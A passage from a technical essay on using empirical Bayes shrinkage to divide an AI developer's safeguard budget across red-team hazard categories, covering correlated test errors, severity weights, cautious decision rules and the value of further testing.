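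A developer with few categories also has a more basic reason to prefer a simple prior. In the normal case above, the total squared error exceeds the oracle's by 3σ⁴/(τ² + σ²), regardless of the number of categories. Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems*, proved that no such fixed limit exists without an assumed shape for the prior. Even when the true values lie in a bounded range, the worst-case total excess grows at least as fast as (log n/log log n)² for n estimates. The excess per estimate becomes negligible only when n is large. A developer with ten categories therefore has little choice but to assume something like a normal prior, and ten numbers are too few to test that assumption.

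### When the estimated spread is zero

The subtraction used to estimate τ² can give zero or a negative number. With ten categories, each with noise variance σ², this happens about 12% of the time when the true τ² equals σ², and about 38% of the time when it is a quarter of σ².

A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. Every shrinkage factor is then zero, every posterior mean equals the estimated prior mean, and the developer splits the whole budget equally. A developer who only moves money between categories makes no changes. Under an L1 limit, all categories tie for first place, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

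An estimate of zero means that the hazard estimates differ by no more than expected from noise alone. The hazards may still not be equally worth spending on. With so little information, an equal split is a mild failure, but the sudden switch between equal and unequal splits is awkward, because two rounds of testing with almost the same results could lead to an equal budget one year and a clearly unequal one the next.

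Tan (2015), in *Improved minimax estimation of a multivariate normal mean under heteroscedasticity*, uses a correction by the statistician Carl Morris that multiplies the amount of shrinkage by (p − 2)/p, where p is the number of estimates. With ten estimates, each one keeps a weight of at least 20%. If the prior mean is 6 and the estimated τ² is zero, an estimate of 12 becomes 7.2 and an estimate of 1 becomes 5. Moon instead keeps the estimated variances slightly above zero. If this floor is very low, the allocation is still almost equal. If it is higher, the developer's choice of floor determines how much the tests count.

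### Errors that several categories share

Moon leaves dependent policies to future work. Independence is more plausible for separate economic studies than for a red team's estimates. If one lenient judge scores the attempts for fraud, cyberattack and influence campaigns, all three estimates will be too high.

The simplest way to represent this is to split each error into a part that all categories share and a part of its own:

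x = θ + shared error + own error.

If the shared part of each error has variance ρσ² and the category-specific part has variance (1 − ρ)σ², each estimate still has noise variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.5, half of the noise variance comes from the shared part.

To compute posterior means with correlated errors, collect the estimates in a vector x and write m for a vector with the prior mean in every position. The posterior means are

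m + T(T + Σ)⁻¹(x − m),

where T is the covariance matrix of the true values and Σ is that of the errors. If neither matrix has entries off the diagonal, this is the earlier formula applied to each category separately.

With equal correlation and independent true values, the matrix formula separates into two corrections. The average of the estimates keeps a weight of

τ²/(τ² + σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)),

and each category's difference from the average keeps a weight of

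τ²/(τ² + σ²(1 − ρ)).

With ten categories, τ² = σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the weight is 0.15 on the overall level of the estimates and 0.67 on the differences between them. Both would be 0.5 if the errors were independent. Shared error makes the overall level less reliable but the differences more reliable, because the shared part cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another.

When the developer knows the prior, overlooking the correlation doesn't necessarily add much error. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (Han and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with categories in pairs, where the errors within a pair have correlation ρ and both the prior and the noise have variance 1. Correcting each estimate separately leaves an expected squared error of 0.5. Using both estimates in the pair reduces it to (2 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²), which is 0.47 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.37 for ρ = 0.9. The correlation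 matters more when the developer also has to learn the prior.

### How many estimates the developer really has

Statisticians have only recently begun to study this question, according to *Normal approximations in nonparametric empirical Bayes* (2026), which lists Han and Zhang's paper among three on the subject. Han and Zhang found that the accuracy with which one can learn a prior depends on an effective sample size, the number of estimates divided by the largest eigenvalue of the errors' correlation matrix. With equal correlation, it is

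J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For ten categories, this gives an effective number of 10 if the errors are independent, 5.3 if ρ = 0.1, and 1.8 if ρ = 0.5. Adding categories hardly helps when ρ = 0.5, since even a hundred are equivalent to only 1.98 independent ones. For any positive ρ, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Han and Zhang proved an upper bound for a method that ignores the correlations, and a lower bound showing that no other method can do much better in the worst case. The upper bound requires an effective sample size larger than some power of log n, so it guarantees nothing for a developer whose effective sample size is two.

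The same ratio decides whether shrinkage toward a fixed point is safe. Tan states the relevant condition, which goes back to Bock (1975), in *Minimax Estimators of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*. Consider rules of the James–Stein type that shrink all estimates by the same fraction, with more shrinkage when the estimates are close to the fixed point. Such a rule can have a total squared error no greater than that of the raw estimates for every set of true values only if

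trace(Σ)/largest eigenvalue of Σ > 2.

The trace is the sum of the noise variances. With equal variances and equal correlation, the ratio is again J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), so ten categories with ρ = 0.5 give a ratio of 1.82, which is too low to meet the condition. Ten categories meet it only if ρ is below 0.44. At ρ = 0.5, the ratio is below 2 for any number of categories.

Unequal noise can break the condition even when errors are uncorrelated. In Tan's example with ten estimates, the noise variances are 40, 20, 10, and 1 for each of the other seven. Their sum, 77, is less than twice the largest variance. One very poorly measured category is almost enough to remove the guarantee. Tan also notes that ordinary empirical Bayes rules, which shrink noisy estimates the most, generally lack this guarantee. Berger's older type of rule always has it, but shrinks the precise estimates most, so it improves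 little on the raw estimates when the noise is very unequal.

Failing Bock's condition matters less for a developer who shrinks the estimates toward their average. The shared error doesn't affect the differences from that average, and each category's own error is independent of the others, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The James–Stein guarantee for four or more categories therefore holds for any equal correlation below 1, provided the developer uses (1 − ρ)σ² as the noise variance. This variance is hard to calculate because a test report gives σ², but ρ is usually unknown.

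### Too much shrinkage

Suppose the developer ignores the correlation and subtracts the full σ² from the observed variance of the estimates. The shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it adds nothing to their spread. The expected variance of the estimates is τ² + (1 − ρ)σ², and the subtraction leaves only τ² − ρσ². The resulting shrinkage factor is about

(τ² − ρσ²)/(τ² + (1 − ρ)σ²).

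With τ² = σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives a factor of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, but the correct factor for differences is 1/1.5 = 0.67. The developer has mistaken half of the real variation between the hazards for noise. If ρσ² is as large as τ², the subtraction gives zero on average. Even with ρ = 0.5, a developer with ten categories would estimate τ² as zero 26% of the time. A developer who subtracted the correct noise variance would get zero only 4% of the time.

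Raw estimates keep a weight of 1, which is just as far from 0.67 as 0.33 is. In fact James and Stein's risk formula gives an exact boundary. Their adjustment beats the raw estimates as long as the amount of shrinkage is less than twice the best amount. Ignoring correlation multiplies it by 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the careless developer's squared error for the differences is therefore exactly the same as with no shrinkage, and for higher correlations it is worse. (Replacing negative shrinkage factors by zero improves matters a little.)

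Shared errors don't always lead to too much shrinkage. Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, took measurements of gene activity from 119 human livers, drew two random groups of five, and compared the groups for 10,000 genes. Since the groups were random, there were no real differences between them, and the standardised result for any single gene followed a normal distribution with variance 1. But the 10,000 results from one comparison often departed from that distribution, with much more spread in some comparisons and less in others, because the activity of many genes rises and falls together.

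They then added these errors to simulated true effects, 60% of which were zero, and ran four existing empirical Bayes programs. When the noise was more spread out than expected, all four programs overestimated the variation in the true effects, and when it was less spread out, they underestimated it. The programs did reasonably well with independent noise. Sun and Stephens call pooling information across estimates the method's "Achilles' heel" when errors are correlated.

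Correlated errors can make a developer shrink its estimates too much or too little, depending on what the categories share. A lenient judge raises all the estimates, which leaves their spread too small and causes too much shrinkage. An attack team that is excellent at hacking and weak at biology raises some estimates and lowers others, which makes the hazards look more different than they are, so the developer shrinks too little.

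Sun and Stephens also found that strong correlations may not matter if they are confined to a few categories. If errors are perfectly correlated within pairs but independent between pairs, a large set of estimates has almost the expected distribution. A weaker correlation that runs through the whole set does distort the prior. A single judge for all ten categories is therefore a bigger threat to the estimated prior than, for example, one specialist who tests both chemical and biological misuse.

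Their program, cashr, estimates the distribution of the noise together with the prior. This works because correlation mostly changes the number of moderately large values, while real effects also produce very large ones. Telling the two patterns apart takes a detailed histogram, which ten estimates can't provide. A developer would have to estimate ρ some other way, for instance by having a second team and a second judge repeat part of the tests.

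### Errors in the overall level

Even a developer who knows ρ will have trouble estimating the prior mean m, because the natural estimate, the average of the estimates across categories, contains the whole shared error. With ten categories, τ² = σ² = 1 and independent errors, this average has a standard error of 0.45. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.81, and adding categories can't reduce it below 0.71.

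The size of this loss depends on the limit on spending changes. In the following example, m = 1, τ² = σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5, and there are so many categories that, in effect, only the shared error is random. The planner's L2 limit is scaled so that the squared change in spending averages 1 across categories. The table shows the average benefit per category at particular values of the shared error (standard deviation about 0.7) and averaged over all its possible values.

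| Rule | No shared error | Shared error +0.7 | Shared error −0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Empirical Bayes, correlation ignored | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Empirical Bayes, correlation known | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Oracle | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The same increase for every category would yield 1.00, and perfect knowledge of every true value would yield 1.41. The shared error does not affect the oracle, which is given that m is 1 and can subtract the difference between the average and 1.

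The plug-in rule does best when the tests exaggerate every hazard. Adding the same amount to all estimates brings their ratios closer to 1, as shrinkage does. In this example, a shared error of exactly +0.5 makes the raw estimates proportional to the oracle's posterior means, so the plug-in rule happens to be optimal. Empirical Bayes then shrinks estimates that are already too equal.

When the tests understate every hazard by 0.7, the average estimate is only 0.3, and the plug-in rule cuts funding for many categories that deserve more. The careless developer shrinks the estimates heavily toward the average, which prevents most of these cuts and explains the 1.25. Heavy shrinkage stops helping if the understatement gets larger. With a shared error of −1.4, the average estimate is below zero, and shrinking toward it leads the developer to cut almost everything. The benefit is then −0.14 for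 empirical Bayes with the correlation ignored and 0.45 for the plug-in rule.

Averaged over the shared error, ordinary empirical Bayes therefore performs worse than the plug-in rule here, and even the version with the correct ρ performs only slightly better than that rule. The developer lacks outside knowledge of the general level of net benefits, and shrinkage cannot supply it. This case is unfavorable to shrinkage because all categories have the same noise variance, and posterior means help most when the noise is unequal.

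When a developer moves money within a fixed total under an L2 limit, the shared error cancels and does not affect the allocation. With equal noise, all the rules in the table then give the same allocation, unless the estimated τ² is zero. The shared error still matters when a developer divides a whole budget in proportion to the estimates, because their overall level affects how unequal the shares are.

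The effect of a shared error also depends on whether it adds to the estimates or multiplies them. Two categories with net benefits of 9 and 3 should get 75% and 25% of the money. If the developer overestimates both by 50%, the estimates are 13.5 and 4.5, and the shares stay the same. Posterior-mean shares also stay the same, provided the standard errors are right for the estimates as reported. But if both estimates are too high by 3, they become 12 and 6, and the shares move to 67% and 33%. If both are too low by 2, they become 7 and 1, and the second category's share falls to 12.5%.

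A judge that misses a third of harmful answers in every category causes a multiplicative error, while one that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers causes an error closer to additive. The second error is unlikely to stay equal across categories after the conversion to net benefit. In the earlier figures, each percentage point of attack success rate was worth $0.65 per dollar spent for fraud but only about $0.05 for cyberattack. Two extra points on both success rates would therefore raise fraud's net benefit from 12 to 13.3 and cyberattack's from 1 to 1.1.

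### Correlated risks

The true risks may also be correlated. A model that is unusually good at writing code could pose a higher risk of both cyberattack and fraud. This kind of correlation helps the developer because the estimate for one category then gives information about others.

The matrix formula shows the difference for two categories with a prior mean of 5, prior and noise variances of 1, and estimates of 7 and 5.

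| What is correlated (0.5) | First posterior mean | Second posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| The true risks | 5.93 | 5.27 |
| The errors | 6.07 | 4.73 |

If the true risks are correlated, the high estimate in the first category is evidence that the second risk is higher too. If the errors are correlated, the high estimate is evidence that the tests exaggerated both risks, so the second posterior mean falls below its raw estimate. When the true risks and the errors are equally correlated, these effects cancel and the posterior means are 6 and 5 again.

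The estimates alone can't show whether the 0.5 comes from the risks or from the errors, because their covariance matrix, T + Σ, is the same in both cases. So if estimates for fraud and cyberattack tend to rise together from one model to the next, a developer can't conclude that the underlying risks do too. Repeating the tests with independent teams and judges would help, since a real risk should show up in both sets of results.

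When all true risks share a common component, shrinking estimates toward the average helps the developer. The average then rises and falls with the true overall level of risk, and noisy estimates should be pulled toward that level.

### When precision predicts the true value

The analysis so far assumes that a category's noise variance is unrelated to its true net benefit. But developers probably do the most testing on the hazards they fear most. If those fears are justified, estimates will be more precise for dangerous categories than for minor ones, and shrinking them all toward one mean will cause systematic errors.

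Chen (2026), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied this problem with data on economic mobility in US neighbourhoods. One measure was the chance that a Black child from a poor family reaches the top fifth of household incomes. Neighbourhoods with many poor Black families provide more data and so have more precise estimates, but children there also tend to do less well. The noisy estimates therefore tend to come from neighbourhoods with above-average mobility, and standard empirical Bayes pulls them down too far.

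Chen ran simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, in which standard methods achieved on average 70% of the possible reduction in squared error, and for some measures only 50%. Chen also tried to select the neighbourhoods with the highest mobility, as a housing programme in Seattle had done. For several measures, selecting by the standard method gave worse neighbourhoods than selecting by the raw estimates. The standard method still did better on the measure the programme used, where precision and mobility were less closely related.

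Chen's remedy lets the prior depend on the standard error. It estimates the mean and variance of the true values at each level of precision and shrinks every estimate toward the mean for its level. It achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for all 15 measures. In the selection exercise, its median improvement over the standard method was 2.6 times as large as the standard method's improvement over the raw estimates.

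Suppose that five feared hazard categories have an average net benefit of 8 and a noise variance of 1, while five minor ones have an average of 2 and a noise variance of 12. Within each group, the true values have a variance of 4. A developer who treats all ten alike would use a prior mean of 5 and a variance of 13, because the gap between the groups adds 9. A minor category with an estimate of 2 then gets a posterior mean of 3.4, whereas a separate prior for the minor group would give 2. If noise raises the estimate to 6, the posterior mean is 5.5 instead of 3. The minor category gets too much money in both cases. For minor categories, the shared prior gives an expected squared error of 6.2, about half that of the raw estimates but twice that of a separate prior.

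The opposite pattern is just as plausible. Tests for biological misuse may need scarce experts and laboratory work, so one of the most feared hazards may have one of the noisiest estimates. This resembles Chen's neighbourhoods. If the noisy group in the example had the average of 8, a category with an estimate of 8 would get a posterior mean of only 6.6, and the developer would underfund a serious hazard because it is hard to test.

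Ten categories are too few for Chen's method, which fits a smooth curve through estimates from a very large number of neighbourhoods. A developer could instead sort the categories into two groups and shrink each estimate toward its group's average. In the earlier equal-noise calculation, estimating each additional mean uses up one more category's worth of information, so the developer would achieve 1 − 4/J of the possible improvement. With ten categories, that is 60% instead of 70%. Moon uses a similar approach with three types of policy, but each type has at least 32 policies, while three groups of hazards would have only three or four categories each.

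Polyanskiy and Wu open their paper with a case in which the estimates clearly should be grouped. Ten estimates have a noise variance of 1, with five between −2.4 and 1.5 and five between 8.3 and 10.6. When the James–Stein formula is used to shrink all ten toward their common average, each estimate keeps 97% of its own weight, because the gap between the groups makes the estimated τ² very large. The developer would gain or lose almost nothing. When each group is shrunk toward its own average, estimates in the first group keep 84% of their own weight and those in the second keep 38%. So if the noise is equal, using a single prior for unlike categories mostly misses a chance to improve the estimates. It does real damage when the noise is unequal and related to the size of the hazard, so a developer should ask why some categories have been tested less before shrinking their estimates toward the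 rest.

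## Catastrophic hazards, worst-case rules and spending on more tests

A developer who uses posterior means takes money from categories with high estimates but little testing. In the six-category example, the category with the highest estimate was also barely tested, and its share of the budget fell from 35% to 21%. That cut is easy to accept for fraud, but much harder for help with making a pandemic pathogen, when the first few tests went badly and nobody has had time to run more. Most high estimates based on so few tests are overestimates, but underfunding a category whose estimate is not too high could do more damage than the developer prevents by funding the others correctly.

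Part of this objection goes away if the developer shrinks the right quantity.

### Shrink the rates, then multiply by severity

Spending on a catastrophic hazard is valuable mainly because each incident would do so much damage, and a red team doesn't measure that damage. It is therefore useful to split the benefit into two factors:

benefit = rate × severity weight.

The rate here is how many percentage points another $1 million takes off the attack success rate. The severity weight is the expected yearly harm from each percentage point of attack success. Fraud and biological misuse may well have similar rates, but their severity weights are not similar.

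An example with invented figures has ten hazard categories. Eight are ordinary, with a severity weight of 1, and two are catastrophic, with a weight of 10. In both groups the true rates have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, and the noise in the estimates also has a variance of 4. The correct method moves each estimated rate halfway toward 5 and then multiplies it by the severity weight.

Suppose the developer multiplies first and then shrinks all ten products toward their common mean. The true products have a mean of 14 and a variance of 407, most of which comes from the gap between the two groups. Multiplying a rate by 10 multiplies its noise variance by 100, so the noise variance is 4 for ordinary products and 400 for catastrophic ones. The shrinkage factors are 0.99 and 0.50, respectively.

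| Category | Estimated rate | Raw product | Products shrunk | Rates shrunk, then multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 7 |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Catastrophic | 9 | 90 | 52 | 70 |

When the developer shrinks the products, a catastrophic category with a typical rate loses more than a third of its value only because most other hazards are less deadly. If all ten estimated rates were 5, the two catastrophic categories should get 71% of a budget split in proportion to the benefits, but shrinking the products would give them 61%. Shrinking the rates before multiplying still lowers the most alarming estimate, from 90 to 70, but that reduction is justified because a rate of 9 is probably partly due to luck.

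With a severity weight of 1,000, the catastrophic categories get more than 99% of the money under either method. The allocation then depends far more on the developer's guess about severity than on any adjustment to the test results.

Moon also shrinks first and applies the planner's weights afterwards. So do Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, a paper about choosing which tests to run on an AI agent. They give each test scenario a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. They then multiply it by a failure probability that combines the scenario's own trials with a prediction from similar scenarios. The mean of that probability is

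(1 + 2 × predicted rate + failures)/(4 + trials).

If the prediction is 25% and the only trial so far has failed, the result is 50%, where the raw estimate would be 100%.

Multiplying a hazard's posterior mean rate by its expected severity is correct only if rate and severity are independent given the data. The severity weight also has to be an expected value. If severity is 1 with 90% probability and 91 with 10% probability, its expected value is 10, so a developer who used the most likely value, 1, would understate the hazard tenfold.

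The rates must also be comparable. A developer probably has stricter filters for biological misuse than for fraud, so another $1 million may buy a smaller reduction in biological misuse. The catastrophic categories would then need their own prior, but there are only two of them, and the James–Stein formula needs at least four to estimate one. The developer would have to take the prior from expert judgement or leave those estimates unadjusted.

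### Caution about benefits and caution about hazards

Posterior means are optimal for a developer who wants to minimise expected harm. Such a developer considers a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $10 million equally bad, and many people would disagree. If they object because large disasters do more harm than their dollar cost reflects, the developer can raise the severity weight and keep using posterior means. But a developer who dislikes acting on uncertain estimates needs a different rule.

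Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, propose choosing the allocation with the highest value of

estimate − c × standard error.

This is the plug-in rule when c = 0. They show that a risk-averse planner acts as if c were positive when the planner's beliefs are normal, with the estimates as means and the standard errors as standard deviations. They recommend setting c high enough that, with 95% probability, the penalised estimates of all possible allocations are simultaneously below the true values. The planner can then choose the allocation with the highest penalised estimate and still trust that estimate as a lower bound. This deals with the optimizer's curse without a prior.

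They tried this on eight US programmes for adults, using estimates of the benefit per dollar of net government cost. The plug-in rule put the whole budget on a set of employment services with an estimate of 1.39 and a standard error of 1.11. With c at about 3.2, the lower bound for that choice was −2.14. The cautious rule put 97% of the budget on health insurance for single adults, which had a lower estimate, 1.16, but a standard error of 0.04. The lower bound for this allocation was 1.04.

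Among six programmes for young people, the rule split the budget almost evenly between the two leading ones, which both had noisy estimates. The estimated benefit fell from 1.84 to 1.64, but the standard error fell from 0.47 to about 0.30, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors that two hazard categories share would not cancel. The rule can allow for them only if the developer knows how strongly the errors are correlated.

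The lower bound and the posterior mean both discount a high estimate from a barely tested category, but only the posterior mean raises a low one. In the six-category example, the barely tested category with an estimate of 1 has a posterior mean of 3.25 and, with c = 2, a lower bound of −5.9.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also proved limits on how far a choice can fall short of the best one. For the plug-in rule, the limit depends on the largest standard error of any option. With a large enough c, it depends only on the standard error of the best option (the most precise one, if several are equally good). This is an improvement when the noisy options are bad, but it doesn't help a developer whose most valuable category is barely tested, which is the case the objection is about.

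Their guarantees become tight as each estimate gets more precise, whereas Moon's guarantees require many policies. A developer with ten noisy estimates is far from meeting either condition.

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, put such rules in a more general form. The planner takes a confidence set, a range of values that contains the true θ with probability of at least 1 − α, and chooses the action a that minimises

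the largest loss L(a, θ) over all θ in the confidence set.

This largest loss is a certificate, an upper bound on the actual loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. Andrews and Chen proved that no other way of producing certified decisions does better, as long as the planner picks the right confidence set. For any other certified decision, the values of θ for which its certificate holds also form a confidence set, and minimising the worst-case loss over that set gives a certificate at least as strong.

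Certificates are useful to a manager who can't check the analysis. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the existing budget has a known loss of 0.3. If the manager adopts the analyst's proposal only when its certificate is 0.3 or lower, the expected loss is at most 0.3 + α(1 − 0.3), however bad the analyst's other choices were. With α = 5%, this bound is 0.335.

Andrews and Chen also applied the method to choosing among AI models, using noisy quality scores adjusted for price. Among open-weight models, GLM 5.3 had a slightly higher estimate than Mimo 2.5 but a much larger standard error. The cautious rule chose Mimo 2.5, with a better guarantee than the other methods could give for GLM 5.3.

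A cautious rule's recommendation depends on how the planner defines the loss. In another of their examples, the planner must decide whether to adopt a single measure whose estimated benefit is normally distributed. If the loss is the negative of the benefit, the planner should adopt the measure only when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero (for α = 5%). If the loss is the shortfall from what a fully informed planner would have achieved, and the confidence interval is the usual two-sided one, the planner should adopt the measure whenever the estimate is positive, regardless of the confidence level.

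For hazards, the definition can reverse the recommendation. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two measures. The first would halve the harm from a barely tested hazard, which is between $4 million and $16 million a year. The second would prevent exactly $4 million of the $10 million of harm that a well-measured hazard causes each year.

- A developer who is cautious about benefits compares the lowest plausible benefit of each measure. That is $2 million for the first and $4 million for the second, so the second wins.
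- A developer who is cautious about harm assumes that the uncertain hazard is $16 million. The first measure then leaves $8 million + $10 million = $18 million of harm, while the second leaves $16 million + $6 million = $22 million, so the first wins.

Both developers use a worst case and the same data. The critic who worries about pandemics means the second kind of caution, but the published rule for dividing budgets uses the first.

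Caution about harm doesn't always favour spending on the barely tested hazard either. If the first measure might remove anywhere from 20% to 80% of the harm, the worst case after funding it is $12.8 million + $10 million = $22.8 million, and the second measure is again the better choice. A standard error for the net benefit combines doubt about the size of a hazard, which is a reason to spend more on it, with doubt about whether the spending works, which is a reason to spend less. A cautious developer therefore has to report the two separately.

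Planning for the worst case also gives teams an incentive to test less, because the less a team tests its hazard, the higher the top of the plausible range and the more money the team gets.

### Capping the adjustment

Some developers will accept expected harm as the goal but distrust the prior. A normal prior gives extreme values almost no probability, so the developer treats an extreme estimate as mostly noise even when it is correct. Suppose one hazard in twenty is worth 100 and the others are worth 5, and a test with a standard error of 20 gives an estimate of 100. The correct posterior mean is almost exactly 100, because a hazard worth 5 would almost never produce that estimate. A normal prior with the same mean and variance gives 56. A developer can't determine from ten categories which of these priors is right.

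Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, describe a simple way to protect such outliers, called limited translation. The analyst shrinks every estimate as usual but never moves any of them by more than a fixed number of standard errors.

They tested it on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of it. With full shrinkage, the expected squared error for a single player could be as much as 4.60 times that of the raw estimate. A cap of 0.68 standard errors reduced this maximum to 1.52 and kept 80% of the overall improvement expected from shrinkage.

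Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was known to be exceptionally good, started the season with an average of .400. Full shrinkage predicted .290 for the rest of the season and the capped version predicted .351. He hit .346. The cap made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, so his early average was mostly bad luck. Full shrinkage raised his prediction to .244, but the capped version raised it only to .218, which increased the largest error in the data. The total squared error was also somewhat higher with this cap than with full shrinkage, but still only a third of the error from using the raw averages.

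Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, give an explicit formula. For a single number per category, and ignoring a small correction for the number of categories, the capped estimate is

x − B(x − average) × min(1, d/|z|).

B is the weight σ²/(τ² + σ²) that shrinkage gives to the average, z is the distance of x from the average in units of √(τ² + σ²), and d is the cap on z. When z is below d, the rule is ordinary shrinkage. With an average of 6, τ² = σ² = 9 and d = 1.5, an estimate of 12 becomes 9, as it would under ordinary shrinkage. An estimate of 30 becomes 26.8, whereas full shrinkage would reduce it to 18.

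As a hazard gets farther from the average, the expected squared error grows without limit under full shrinkage but levels off under the cap. If the normal prior is correct, the cap slightly increases the average error.

A cap protects a barely tested hazard less than it seems to, because it is set in standard errors and so lets the noisiest estimates move the furthest. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, an estimate of 12 can fall by 0.7 if its standard error is 1, but by 2.4 if its standard error is 3.5. The cap also limits upward moves, so a low estimate from a few lucky tests stays too low, as Munson's did. A developer who fears only underfunding could cap downward moves and leave upward ones free. This would put somewhat too much money on noisy categories as a whole, which the developer might reasonably accept in exchange for a lower risk of underfunding a hazard.

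### Paying for more tests

The pandemic example has an obvious answer that none of these rules includes, which is to run more tests before settling the budget. The earlier formula for the gain under an L2 limit with a prior mean of zero shows what this is worth. The gain is about the square root of a sum to which each category contributes

τ⁴/(τ² + σ²).

With τ² = 1, reducing a category's noise variance from 4 to 1 raises its term from 0.2 to 0.5 but takes four times as many independent tests. If one batch of tests has a noise variance of 4, n batches have a variance of 4/n, and the term is n/(n + 4). The first batch adds 0.2, the next three together add 0.3, and the next twelve together add another 0.3. When categories are otherwise alike, the next batch should therefore go to the one with the fewest tests.

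The effect on the whole budget may be small. If nine categories already have a term of 0.5, raising the tenth from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the total gain by 3%, from √4.7 to √5. The extra tests are worth buying only if they cost less than about 3% of the money the developer is moving.

This result depends heavily on severity. If the tenth category has a severity weight of 10, both its variances and its term are 100 times as large, and the extra tests raise the term from 20 to 50. The total gain then increases by 49%, so the developer could spend almost a third of the money on those tests and still come out ahead. High stakes and little testing make shrinkage look dangerous, but they also make further testing unusually valuable. The calculation counts only noise that more tests can reduce.

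Maji and Ghose Chowdhury measured how much a tester can gain by choosing tests well. They used 824 recorded trials of an AI agent built on GPT-4o, covering 70 airline customer service scenarios. They replayed these records 30 times under different rules for choosing the next trial, and scored each rule by the failures it found, weighted by impact. Their main rule draws a failure probability for each scenario from its posterior distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few trials have wide distributions, so the rule sometimes draws a high probability for one of them and runs it again.

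The table gives each rule's score as a percentage of what a tester who knew every recorded outcome in advance could have found.

| Rule for choosing the next trial | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Random draw × impact | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
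| Random draw × impact, with predictions from similar scenarios | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, most of the improvement comes from repeating tests that have already failed, and most of the rest comes from weighting by impact. Borrowing information from similar scenarios, the step that resembles shrinkage, adds about four percentage points at 50 trials and makes no detectable difference beyond 100. Equal testing did badly largely because it used a third of its trials on the 24 of 70 scenarios that never failed, while the main rule used 2.8% of its trials on them.

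These results are good evidence that a developer looking for serious failures shouldn't spread a small test budget evenly, but they don't show how to divide money for safeguards. A tester scores points by rerunning a scenario that has already failed several times, although the repeat teaches the developer little and prevents no harm. The experiment also ignores whether anyone could fix the failures and at what cost. Even for testing, the best plan depends on the goal. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury point out that spreading trials over more scenarios can be better for estimating average accuracy, and a developer who needs an estimate for every hazard category is closer to that situation.

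Adaptive testing also produces more of the estimates that are hardest to use, because a scenario that happens to pass its first trials gets few more. If its estimated failure rate is too low by chance, further testing is unlikely to correct it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a few trials without failures as proof of safety. A developer who divided the safeguard budget according to the raw estimates would make that mistake.

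## Simulations in which the true values are known

A developer never learns the true net benefit of spending on a hazard category, so it can't check which rule would have averted more harm. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true values, gives both rules only noisy estimates, and scores each allocation against the truth. Moon did this for government policies and Yamin for cash transfers to poor households. Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, simulated a choice among experiments on news headlines. Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, compared versions of messages to Facebook users.

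None of these simulations involves hazards. How well their results apply to hazards depends on the number of units, whether the true values follow the kind of prior the method assumes, and whether the errors are independent.

| Study | Number of units | True values follow the assumed prior? | Independent errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 30 to 600 policies | Yes | Yes |
| Coey and Hung | Varied, including 1,000 experiments | In some versions | Yes |
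| Dimmery and colleagues | 3 to 72 versions of a message | No | Yes |
| Yamin | All surveyed households outside a training sample of 500 | No | No |

### When the assumed prior is right

Moon started from real policies in three groups, aimed at the climate, children and adults. For each group, Moon estimated the mean and spread of the true benefits and costs, then drew new true values from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. Each simulated policy also received the noise level of a randomly chosen real policy from its group. These noise levels vary widely, with a standard error of the benefit per dollar of about 0.6 for a college scholarship in Michigan and 35 for a pair of tax credits. Moon ran 500 repetitions for each number of policies, under the L1, L2 and L∞ limits on spending changes.

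The plug-in rule performed poorly under all three limits, and adding policies didn't help. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior did well under all three. The nonparametric version, which doesn't assume a shape for the prior, seemed to approach the oracle under the L2 and L∞ limits as the number of policies grew, but not under L1, where all the money goes to one policy and Moon's theorems provide no guarantee.

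The simulation favored the normal version because the true values came from exactly the family of distributions that it assumes. Still, the simulation shows that the method works with a realistic number of policies when its assumptions hold, which the theorems can't show because they leave their constants unspecified. A developer whose estimates are about equally noisy should expect a smaller advantage over raw estimates.

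Coey and Hung studied a simpler decision, in which the planner selects the best tenth of the candidates and treats them all the same. A developer does something similar when it decides which hazard categories get a dedicated team. Their data came from the news site Upworthy, which tested headlines and images on its readers between 2013 and 2015. They fitted a prior to the results of 4,677 experiments and treated it as the true distribution of effects. They then drew new true effects and noisy estimates from it 1,000 times for each number of experiments they simulated.

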